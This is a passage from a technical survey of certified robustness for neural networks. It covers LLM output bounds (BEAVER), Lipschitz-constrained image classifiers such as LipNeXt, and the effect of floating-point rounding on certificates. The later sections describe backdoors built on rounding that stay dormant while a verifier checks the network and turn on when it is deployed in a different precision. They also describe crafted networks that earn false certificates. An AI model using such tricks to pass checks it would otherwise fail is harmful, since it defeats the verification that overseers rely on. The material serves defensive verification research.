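For whole models and large sets of changes, researchers use random sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) cites statistical certificates against changes to tokens and embeddings, and others that cover bias, multi-turn conversations and an agent's choice of tools. Some use randomised smoothing, and others test random cases and calculate a confidence interval. If 3,000 random versions of the 20-word sentence all pass, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. An attacker needs only one failing version, and this bound allows up to about 3.7 trillion among the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible versions.

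*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives another probabilistic certificate, a bound on how far the output of part of a model moves under random disturbances. The bound grows only slowly with the number of inputs covered, but the proof assumes that each part has a known Lipschitz constant, which is the hard thing to establish.

### Composing errors block by block

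A Lipschitz constant can also bound the effect of replacing part of a model. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, makes an explicit copy of each transformer block, measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's, and stores the results in a certificate with cryptographic hashes of the weights. Anyone with the files can repeat the measurements. A theorem, which Andric proved in the proof assistant Lean, combines the errors of the separate blocks:

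total error ≤ sum over all blocks of (error of the block × product of the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks)

The proof of this inequality is sound, but its premises have not been shown to hold for real models. The theorem requires each block's error limit and Lipschitz constant to hold for every input. For TinyLlama, a 22-block model with 1.1 billion parameters, Andric set the error limits to the largest errors on ten prompts, which total 251 tokens. The Lipschitz constants combine a formula for attention with certified local bounds for the dense layers, and those bounds hold only within a radius of 1. The constants also omit the residual connection around the dense layers, but including it would change them by only about 0.1%.

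Andric lists constants for five blocks, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, the theorem multiplies the first block's error of 0.002 by more than 10¹⁰⁰, while the largest error observed anywhere in the combined model was 2.13. In another experiment, Andric changed block 15 so that its output moved by up to 4.26, and the final hidden vectors moved by up to 42.23, about ten times as far. The theorem's factor for the same change, the product of the constants for the six later blocks, would be around 10³¹.

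The combined copy matched the original's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, to within 0.00006. A close match was expected because Andric copied the weights directly, so the differences came only from the numerical details of the two programs. BlockCert is useful as a reproducible record of how two implementations behave on listed prompts, but Andric says it guarantees nothing about other inputs.

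### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

BEAVER avoids Lipschitz constants by bounding the probability that a model's response to one fixed prompt passes a given check. The check can be any deterministic program that reads the finished response, such as a search for leaked email addresses.

The method explores the tree of possible responses. At each step it takes the most probable sequence it has not yet resolved. If the sequence is unfinished, the program runs the model once to get the probability of every next token. If it is complete, the program applies the check. Suppose the responses found to pass have a total probability of 0.55, those found to fail have 0.15, and unresolved sequences have the remaining 0.30. The true probability of passing is then between 0.55 and 0.85. These limits hold whenever the program stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that exploring the most probable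 sequence first resolves everything above a chosen probability in the fewest runs of the model.

The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using requests combined with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counts as risky if its probability of passing is certainly below 90%, safe if it is certainly at least 90%, and open otherwise. The table gives the results for 300 prompts per task.

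| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Like BEAVER, a method that drew random responses and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones gave sound bounds. But on toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the computation. Random draws often repeat likely responses, which adds no information. Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with a 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues, which gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful output, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

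Because the 300 prompts are a random sample of a larger collection of hostile prompts, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the whole collection is risky for every model on the email task. A further test covered two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still certified risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other, so checking only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

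BEAVER's guarantee is narrower than a safety budget. It covers responses to a single, undisturbed prompt, drawn at the model's standard randomness setting. A "safe" result allows up to one response in ten to fail, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the check, which for toxicity is another neural network. The method also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get for a commercial model.

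An engineer could account for disturbances to a prompt by running BEAVER on every version in a finite list. Wadhwa and colleagues verified 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, so at that rate the 4,851 versions with at most two changed words would take about seven hours. This would give a guarantee about changes to text for a whole model with billions of parameters. However, the longest responses they tested had only 32 tokens, and the number of likely sequences grows quickly with length. For an ordinary chatbot answer of hundreds of tokens, most of the probability would remain unresolved.

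## Training a network so that it can be certified

Image classifiers are easier to certify than language models, but an ordinarily trained classifier still has a Lipschitz bound far too large to be useful, because its training rewards correct answers without limiting the network's sensitivity. An engineer who wants a useful budget usually has to limit that sensitivity during training.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) compares an ordinary network with a similar one trained for certification, on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255. The ordinary network classified 85.7% of the test images correctly, but its global Lipschitz bound certified 0.0%. The network trained for certification classified 77.0% correctly and certified 58.4%. An attack within the radius cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 31.9%, so many of its correct predictions were not robust. But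 the bound also failed to certify the images that the network still classified correctly under attack.

Training has to raise the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound, either by moving the decision boundaries away from the images or by making the bound tighter. Shrinking the weights of a finished network doesn't raise this ratio. If we divide the example network's output weights by ten, its Lipschitz bound falls from 2 to 0.2, but the margin at (1, 0.5) also falls, from 1 to 0.1, so the budget is still 0.5.

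### Penalising the bound

The method of Leino and colleagues, globally robust training, gives the network one extra class, which means "cannot certify". Its score is

the largest value of (competitor's score + L · r) over all competitors

At (1, 0.5) the example network's scores are 1.5 and 0.5, and L is 2. For a radius of 0.3, the extra class scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, so the first class has the highest score and the answer is certified. For a radius of 0.6, the extra class has the highest score, 1.7, so the answer is not certified. This test is a rearranged form of the certification rule from the first section.

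The extra class is never the right answer, so a standard training loss penalises the network whenever that class scores highly. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty by raising the margin or by lowering L. During training the program estimates the layers' norms by power iteration. (Tobler and colleagues later found their bugs in the published code for this method.)

Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants can certify a finite set of inputs, some other classifier gives the same answers and certifies all of them with its global constant. Other researchers had expected global constants to be too large for certification. The proof constructs a function that grows with the distance to the nearest class boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. Training may not find such a function. The trained network's true constant was at least 70% of the computed bound on CIFAR-10 and at least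 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Using 70% of the CIFAR-10 bound instead would have raised the certified share from 58% to 64%, so a tighter bound could have added at most about six points.

Larger networks need residual connections, which make the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant much looser. If a block computes x + g(x), the usual bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g. Suppose g(x) = −x/2. The block then halves every change in its input, but its bound is 1.5, and over 12 blocks the bound grows to about 130. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, avoided this by making g a single convolution and moving the activation outside the block. The whole block is then one linear map whose norm can be estimated directly. With 12 blocks, their network, LiResNet, reached 66.3% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10,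 against 60.0% with conventional residual blocks. A plain network without residual connections reached 59.2%, and with 18 blocks it failed to train.

The same paper also introduces a new loss, EMMA, because the extra class responds to only one competitor at a time. Early in training on Tiny-ImageNet, the highest-scoring wrong class changed between consecutive passes through the data for more than 30% of the images, so work on one boundary could undo work on another. EMMA adds an allowance to the score of every wrong class. It caps the radius for each class at what the network can already certify, up to the target, so training concentrates on correct answers first. On Tiny-ImageNet, EMMA raised certified robust accuracy from 28.8% to about 30%.

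With both changes, LiResNet became the first network with deterministic certificates on ImageNet, reaching 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The program checked all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

### Layers that preserve distances

A penalty only encourages small norms. Another approach is to build layers that cannot stretch their input at all. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity, and then, as Luo and colleagues show,

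‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖²

for every vector v. The matrix rotates or reflects its input and leaves every distance unchanged.

Using orthogonal weight matrices removes the misalignment between layers that made the product of norms loose (9 instead of 3 for the earlier pair of layers). An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so for a product of any number of them, the bound and the true Lipschitz constant are both 1.

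The example network's W1 is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, and the slack at inputs such as (0.2, 1) came from ReLU, which erases any change to a negative value. If we replace ReLU with the absolute value, the scores become |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂|. At (0.2, 1) these are 1.2 and 0.8, so the margin is 0.4 and the budget is 0.2. This is the distance to the nearest tie, at (0, 1), and the budget now equals the true distance at every other input too. The budget at (0.2, 1) is smaller than the ReLU network's 0.6 because the new network is a different classifier with a nearer boundary. Even with a tight bound, the loss still has to push the boundaries away from the data. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, trained without regard to margins, can have correct certificates with radii close to zero.

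They sort the ways of keeping matrices orthogonal into three groups:

- **Penalties** add the squared size of WᵀW − I to the loss. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, so their norms may still exceed 1.
- **Parameterisations** let the optimiser adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it. One choice is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation by an angle that training can choose freely. The program has to repeat this calculation, and differentiate through it, at every training step.
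- **Manifold optimisation** starts with orthogonal weights and makes every update a rotation, so the weights never leave the set of orthogonal matrices.

Some parameterisations guarantee only that the norm is at most 1, but their layers tend to become almost orthogonal by the end of training.

Convolutions, which image networks usually use to combine neighbouring pixels, are harder to make orthogonal than dense matrices. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), applies a Fourier transform in each orthogonal convolutional layer and works with complex numbers, which takes more memory and computation. Its loss also puts less weight on images that already have more than enough margin, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

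### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, uses manifold optimisation and has no convolutions. It divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector of up to 5,792 values, called channels. The vectors pass through 32 identical blocks, then a pooling step and an output layer.

**Updating the weights.** An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix W slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt multiplies W by exp(A), where A is computed from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so the product is too. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but in a large network each update is small, and the first few terms of its power series, I + A + A²/2, are usually accurate enough. LipNeXt uses more terms when A is larger.

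The three-term formula lengthens some vectors by at most about 2 parts in 10 million per update. A thousand updates could raise a matrix's norm by up to about 0.02%, which would make the budget too large. After every pass through the training data, the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Without this reset, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. Training also runs in a 16-bit number format, and rounding at that precision is a serious problem for certification. Murray's certifier, which allows for rounding, certifies nothing in the 16-bit format he tested.

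**Combining neighbouring patches.** A convolution that averages neighbours erases a pattern of alternating 1s and −1s, so it does not preserve distances. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on one channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. Each block therefore shifts one sixteenth of the channels left by one patch, one sixteenth right, one sixteenth up and one sixteenth down, and leaves the rest in place. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its transpose reverses the mixing afterwards, so that different combinations of channels move in each block. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts reduced certified robust accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel reduced it to 67.4%, possibly because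 the network lost information about position.

**Activation.** After applying another orthogonal matrix, the block takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The absolute value cannot increase the distance between two numbers, and unlike ReLU, it preserves the size of negative numbers.

**Pooling.** The network pools each channel by taking its l2 norm over all patches. This norm cannot change by more than the channel does, so everything before the output layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in exact arithmetic. The budget is then the margin divided by the distance between two rows of the output matrix.

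### Results on ImageNet

The table compares LipNeXt with its predecessors. LiResNet++, from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), adds orthogonal dense layers to LiResNet. "Generated images" means that a diffusion model supplied extra training pictures.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 or 86 million (sources differ) | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
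| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt has much higher certified robust accuracy than LiResNet. At 36/255, it leads the better BRONet by only half a point with 23 times as many parameters, although it classifies undisturbed images much better. Unlike LipNeXt, BRONet was trained with generated images, so the comparison probably understates what LipNeXt can do.

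Training is fast for networks of this size. On one machine with eight H100 processors, a pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter network and 17.8 minutes for the larger one. LiResNet takes 5.3 minutes and BRONet takes 10.5. If the larger network needed 400 passes, as LiResNet did, training it would take about five days.

### The price in accuracy

Ordinary classifiers passed 90% accuracy on ImageNet in 2021 with the help of much larger training sets. A fairer comparison is ResNet-50, a 2015 design with about 25 million parameters, which reaches about 76% when trained on ImageNet alone. The larger LipNeXt has 80 times as many parameters, but its accuracy is 19 points lower, even without requiring its predictions to be certified.

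Most of this gap comes from deterministic Lipschitz methods rather than from the task itself. A person's answer would not change after a disturbance of 36/255, and the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues does far better at a larger radius, though with only a probabilistic guarantee. Hu, Zou and colleagues suspect that the networks are too small. They cite a proof by Bubeck and Sellke that a smooth classifier can need d times as many parameters as a non-smooth one, where d is the number of input values. They also found that a large number of classes reduces accuracy more under certified training. Going from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 lowered accuracy by about 10% for an ordinary network and about 30% for a certified one.

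Hu and colleagues tested the effect of size on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1:

| Parameters | Wider networks, 32 blocks: clean / certified | Deeper networks, 2,048 channels: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5% / 22.9% | 30.7% / 22.4% |
| 128 million | 43.5% / 24.5% | 43.5% / 24.7% |
| 256 million | 45.8% / 26.2% | 45.8% / 26.2% |
| 512 million | 48.5% / 28.2% | 47.0% / 26.9% |
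| 1 billion | 51.7% / 30.0% | 47.5% / 26.8% |

Each doubling of the network's size through extra width adds between 1.6 and 2 points of certified robust accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth seems to stop helping after 64 blocks, but this is less certain, because another table in the paper gives 28.9% instead of 26.8% for what appears to be the same 128-block network. With either figure, extra width is a better use of a billion parameters than extra depth.

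The trend is steady but slow. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the parameters from one to two billion added 1.3 points at a radius of 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. At that rate, raising the figure at radius 1 from 22.4% to 50% would take about 21 more doublings, or about two million times as many parameters.

More training data may help sooner. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images raised the certified robust accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%. A network twice as large then reached 81.7%, with 92.7% accuracy on undisturbed images, which is not far below that of ordinary classifiers. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points, but they doubt the trend can continue indefinitely. The loss of accuracy on ImageNet will probably shrink as researchers combine larger networks with more images, though larger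 networks alone won't eliminate it.

Later work in 2026 does not appear to have beaten LipNeXt's deterministic results on ImageNet. *LiST* (2026) changes the permitted Lipschitz constant during training instead of fixing it at 1. It divides the constant into equal factors for 18 layers, so a constant of 10 for the whole network allows each layer to stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.14. Its experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

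### Options for an existing model

Someone who already has an ordinary classifier can train a replacement with one of these designs. They need the training data and have to choose a radius in advance, and on a task like ImageNet the replacement is much less accurate.

If the original labels are no longer available, the owner can distil the old model by training a certifiable network to imitate its answers on unlabelled images. The certificates cover only the new network. If the old model gives different answers for two images and the balls around those images overlap, the new network cannot copy both answers and certify them over the full balls.

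Randomised smoothing can use an existing model, but that model has to classify noisy images accurately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares models trained with and without noise on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.5 in the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). With one standard smoothing method, the model trained with noise reached 55.7% certified accuracy, while the model trained without it reached 10.6%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The owner therefore has to retrain the model on noisy images or, as Carlini and colleagues did, put a denoising model in front of it.

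A newer alternative is to build a certifiable classifier on a pretrained model's features. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that this approach beat all the earlier methods it was compared with on ImageNet except those using diffusion models, and ran 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based methods.

An owner who cannot accept the lost accuracy or the extra computation can keep the model as it is. If the network is small, bound propagation may still prove useful properties for individual inputs. For a large ordinary classifier, the global Lipschitz budget will be close to zero, and the owner should treat the model as uncertified.

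## Allowing for rounding in the deployed arithmetic

Most of the certificates described so far are proofs about networks that compute with exact real numbers. A computer rounds most of its results, so the deployed network is a slightly different function. Its answer can change inside a certified ball even if the proof is correct.

Rounding also affects the certifier's own calculations. Murray cites Jin and colleagues, who found adversarial examples inside radii that rounding in the certifier had inflated. Exact fractions or careful error tracking, as in the Gram iteration described earlier, solve that problem. Rounding in the network is harder to handle because the certifier has to bound it at every input in the ball.

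### How rounding changes the output

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one rounded operation. It is 2⁻⁵³ in float64, 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in float32, 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) in float16, and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models.

The order of addition also matters. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in bfloat16. The true sum is 1.0043. Adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is rounded away.

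Numbers can also overflow. The largest finite float16 number is 65,504, and a sum that passes it becomes infinite, even if later terms would have brought it back down.

In the example network, the exact scores at the input (1, 2⁻²⁶) are 1 + 2⁻²⁶ and 1 − 2⁻²⁶. The margin is therefore 2⁻²⁵, and the Lipschitz rule gives a budget of 2⁻²⁶, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. In float32 both scores round to 1, so the classes tie despite the positive budget.

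If we raise the second input to 2⁻²⁵, the scores still tie, but at the next larger float32 number the second score rounds down to 1 − 2⁻²⁴. An input change of 2⁻⁴⁸ has moved the margin from 0 to 2⁻²⁴, a change about 17 million times as large, in a network whose Lipschitz constant is 2. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore treats rounded execution as non-Lipschitz, and a somewhat larger L does not fix the rule.

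### Early false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020) made the first systematic attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns robustness into an optimisation problem. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it, and used the verifier to find an image in the ball around it with almost no margin. Then they made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel to that image until rounding changed the network's classification.

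They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of convolution from the PyTorch library, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Each implementation rounds differently and needed its own search. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the successes.

CROWN resisted this attack because its bounds have slack. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits and none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard could choose the weights, they built a network for which CROWN also issued a false certificate. They also warn against verifying a radius of 0.1 and then claiming only 0.09999. Such a gap isn't guaranteed to be wide enough, especially if an attacker can scale the network's scores.

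Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding inside the verifier. Their network contains a unit that adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets 1. The optimisation software inside MIPVerify got 0, as if it had added the 1 earlier and lost it to rounding.

Zombori and colleagues used this unit as a switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its prediction to the next digit. That pixel is black in every image in the dataset, so a change within the tested radius of 0.1 can trigger the backdoor, and no image is robust. MIPVerify reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same as for the clean network, but the true figure was 100%.

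Random relative changes of about 10⁻⁹ to the weights expose this trick because the two huge numbers no longer cancel, and the changes don't reduce accuracy. The backdoor stops working in about half of the altered networks. In one where it still works, MIPVerify detects it for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to survive this defence, and conclude that a verifier has to cover every order of operations that the hardware might use.

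Later attacks moved the trigger from the input to the execution environment. Murray describes backdoors by Szász and colleagues (2025) that respond to properties of this environment, such as its precision or order of summation. They defeat even verifiers whose own arithmetic is sound, because a proved enclosure of the exact output need not contain the deployed program's output. For example, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, taken from left to right, is 1 in float64 but 0 in float32, because float32 cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. A careful verifier running in float64 encloses the exact value of 1 but not the float32 result of 0. An attacker can use this sum to build a switch that stays off throughout verification and turns on when the operator deploys the network in float32.

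### Counterexamples to a Lipschitz certifier

A global Lipschitz bound usually has far more slack than a complete verifier, so it was unclear whether rounding could produce false certificates when using such a bound. Murray tested this on Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier, which does its own calculations in exact fractions.

Murray's first search started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary with a standard attack, and closed in on the boundary by repeated halving. It found false certificates for all three of the original networks, and he stopped after 30 for each. In float32, the radii of these certificates were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. The radii grew with the unit roundoff, reaching 0.0004 to 0.009 in float16.

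The second search was for failures that a user might meet. It started from unaltered test images, used the networks' usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, and was limited to altered images with whole-number colour values. It found no false certificates. These networks have tiny rounding errors and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin, but the certifier does not confirm either fact.

Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and set the output biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constant does not depend on the biases. In float32, however, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the additions and the output layer's sums lose most of the fine detail. The deviation from exact arithmetic grew by about six orders of magnitude.

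The altered classifier got 98.33% of the digits right, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same alteration, with constants of 3 and 4 million, produced 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing images (Fashion MNIST) and 370 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, or 7.9% of its certificates. All three counts are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples.

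A developer is unlikely to produce such biases by accident. The result matters most to someone certifying a network from another party, since neither the network's test accuracy nor its Lipschitz constants would reveal the problem.

### A check that includes rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts two allowances for rounding:

margin − L · r − E(input) − E(ball) > 0  for every competing class

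The margin here is the one the rounded network produces. The proof bounds how much it can fall within the ball in three steps. First, the exact margin at the same input is lower than the rounded margin by at most E(input). Second, the exact margin at another input in the ball is lower by at most a further L · r. Third, the rounded margin at that second input is lower than the exact margin there by at most E(ball).

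To compute the allowances, the certifier follows the deviation D between the rounded and exact vectors through the network. Leaving out small terms for biases and for numbers close to zero, each layer gives

D_new = (‖W‖ + κ · ‖|W|‖) · D_old + κ · ‖|W|‖ · R

- ‖W‖ is the layer's spectral norm, and ‖|W|‖ is the norm after removing all minus signs from the matrix. The second norm appears because rounding errors depend on the sizes of the products in a sum, and need not cancel when the products do.
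- κ is (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 for a layer with n inputs. While this is small, it is close to (n + 1) · u.
- R is an upper bound on the length of any vector entering the layer. It starts at ‖x‖ + r and grows by a factor of ‖W‖ per layer.

The deviation starts at zero because the network receives its input exactly. In the output layer, the certifier uses the two rows for the competing classes instead of the whole matrix.

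These formulas hold only if no number overflows. Before using them for a layer, the certifier proves that, for any input in the ball, no product or sum in that layer can exceed the largest finite number the format can represent. That proof uses the deviation bound from the previous layer, so the certifier alternates between checking for overflow and computing the deviation bound, layer by layer.

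For the example network at (1, 0.5), the check gives these budgets:

| Format | Unit roundoff | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 0 | 0.5 |
| float32 | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.4999988 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.490 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 0.424 |

The scores at (1, 0.5) are 1.5 and 0.5, which all these formats represent exactly. The actual rounding error there is zero, but the formula allows for the worst case.

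Before deployment, an engineer can recover part of this loss by running the same network in float64. The engineer can then replace the worst-case deviation at the input with the measured distance between the float32 and float64 vectors, plus a tiny bound on float64's own error. The lengths of the float64 vectors, plus the most those vectors could move for any input within the radius, also give a smaller R for the whole ball.

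### What the allowance costs

The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray certified, whether or not the network classified them correctly. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics.

| Test set | Radius | Exact arithmetic | float32, worst case | float32, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
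| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The check also rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. For the networks with inflated biases, it certified nothing at their usual radii.

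CIFAR-10 loses more than half of its certificates because its input vectors are long relative to the radius. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses only 1.16 percentage points, so network size does not explain the loss. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz allowance L · r grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph has a length of about 29 and a radius of 0.141, a ratio of 207, compared with 35 for EMNIST. On average, the rounding allowance is 1.09 times the Lipschitz allowance for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for EMNIST.

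This ratio gets worse for larger images. A 224 by 224 colour photograph whose values average half the range has a length of at least 194, so at a radius of 36/255 the ratio is almost 1,400. The published ImageNet certificates do not include an allowance for rounding, which could be large. Murray's certifier cannot yet process LipNeXt because it handles only dense ReLU networks.

Width has a smaller effect. On the physics data, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 units raised the worst-case penalty from 0.42 to 5.93 points. With float64 measurements, the penalty stayed at or below 1.4 points.

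### Comparison with ERAN

The only other public verifier Murray knows of that allows for rounding and has run on networks of this size is ERAN, which uses a form of bound propagation called DeepPoly. Its version for graphics processors adds an allowance for rounding to every product in its analysis.

ERAN's own float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray attributes much of this to the analysis running in float32. He therefore also built a more generous version that analyses the network in float64 and undercounts the float32 rounding. The table compares that version's certified robust accuracy with that of his own certifier, using float64 measurements.

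| Test set | Murray: exact / float32 | ERAN, generous version: exact / float32 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40% / 95.31% | 97.09% / 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% / 79.08% | 49.43% / 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% / 27.52% | 41.26% / 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% / 75.01% | 74.46% / 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% / 70.06% | 54.54% / 0.69% |

The two tools use different norms, so the drop in certified accuracy within each tool is more informative than the difference between them. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly has the higher certified accuracy before rounding is included, because its bounds are tighter, but it loses over nine tenths of that accuracy once rounding is included. Its rounding allowances compound through every layer and every unit, whereas Murray's certifier uses a single deviation term that grows with the layers' norms. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds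 per input on a laptop, and ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

In float64, both tools kept all their certificates after allowing for rounding. For a small network such as a collision-avoidance controller, the simplest remedy may be to deploy it in float64.

### The width limit

A dense layer with n inputs adds n products for each output. In the worst case, all the rounding errors have the same sign, and the relative error reaches about n · u. Once n · u approaches 1, the error can be as large as the sum, so the bound is useless.

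| Format | Width 128 | Width 3,072 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000008 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| float16 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 2 |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | 12 | 16 |

When n · u exceeds 1, the exact formula, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, grows exponentially. It gives 3.5 for width 3,072 in float16 and about 8.6 million for width 4,096 in bfloat16. Murray's certifier rejects any network with a layer where n · u is 1 or more, which rules out CIFAR-10 in float16 because it has 3,072 inputs. Certification can also fail well below this limit. The digit classifier's widest layer has an n · u of only 0.38 in float16, but the certifier certified none of the images.

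These bounds are loose for typical data, where errors partly cancel, but severe failures do occur. If a program adds 4,096 ones in sequence in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because 257 is not representable and rounds back to 256. Adding 3,072 ones the same way in float16 gives 2,048. Adding the ones in pairs, then repeatedly adding the resulting sums in pairs, gives the right answer in both cases.

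Modern accelerators usually avoid this by multiplying 16-bit numbers and accumulating the products in float32. The product of two float16 or two bfloat16 numbers fits exactly into float32, unless it is extremely large or small. The error of the sum then depends on float32's unit roundoff, and the program rounds to 16 bits only once, when it stores the result. For width 4,096 in bfloat16, the worst-case error per layer falls from 16 to roughly 0.0002 for the sum plus 0.004 for storage.

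Numerical analysts have worked out error bounds for this kind of arithmetic. Murray cites Blanchard and colleagues (2020) on graphics processors and El Arar and colleagues (2026) on neural networks. But El Arar and colleagues analyze one execution at one input and assume that nothing overflows, while a certificate needs a bound for the whole ball. Murray leaves that extension to future work. It would remove the width limit for most current models, but it would not prevent the loss of certificates. The storage error alone is far larger than float32's unit roundoff, and float32 rounding already eliminates most of the CIFAR-10 certificates in the worst-case check.

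### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the C code that runs the network. Unlike the ONNX file, the code specifies the number formats and the order in which each operation's arithmetic is written. General software verifiers can already analyze floating-point arithmetic, and engineers use them to find bugs in industrial code.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of an error such a tool can catch. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but in float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that assumes SoftSign never decreases would therefore be wrong for the float32 program.

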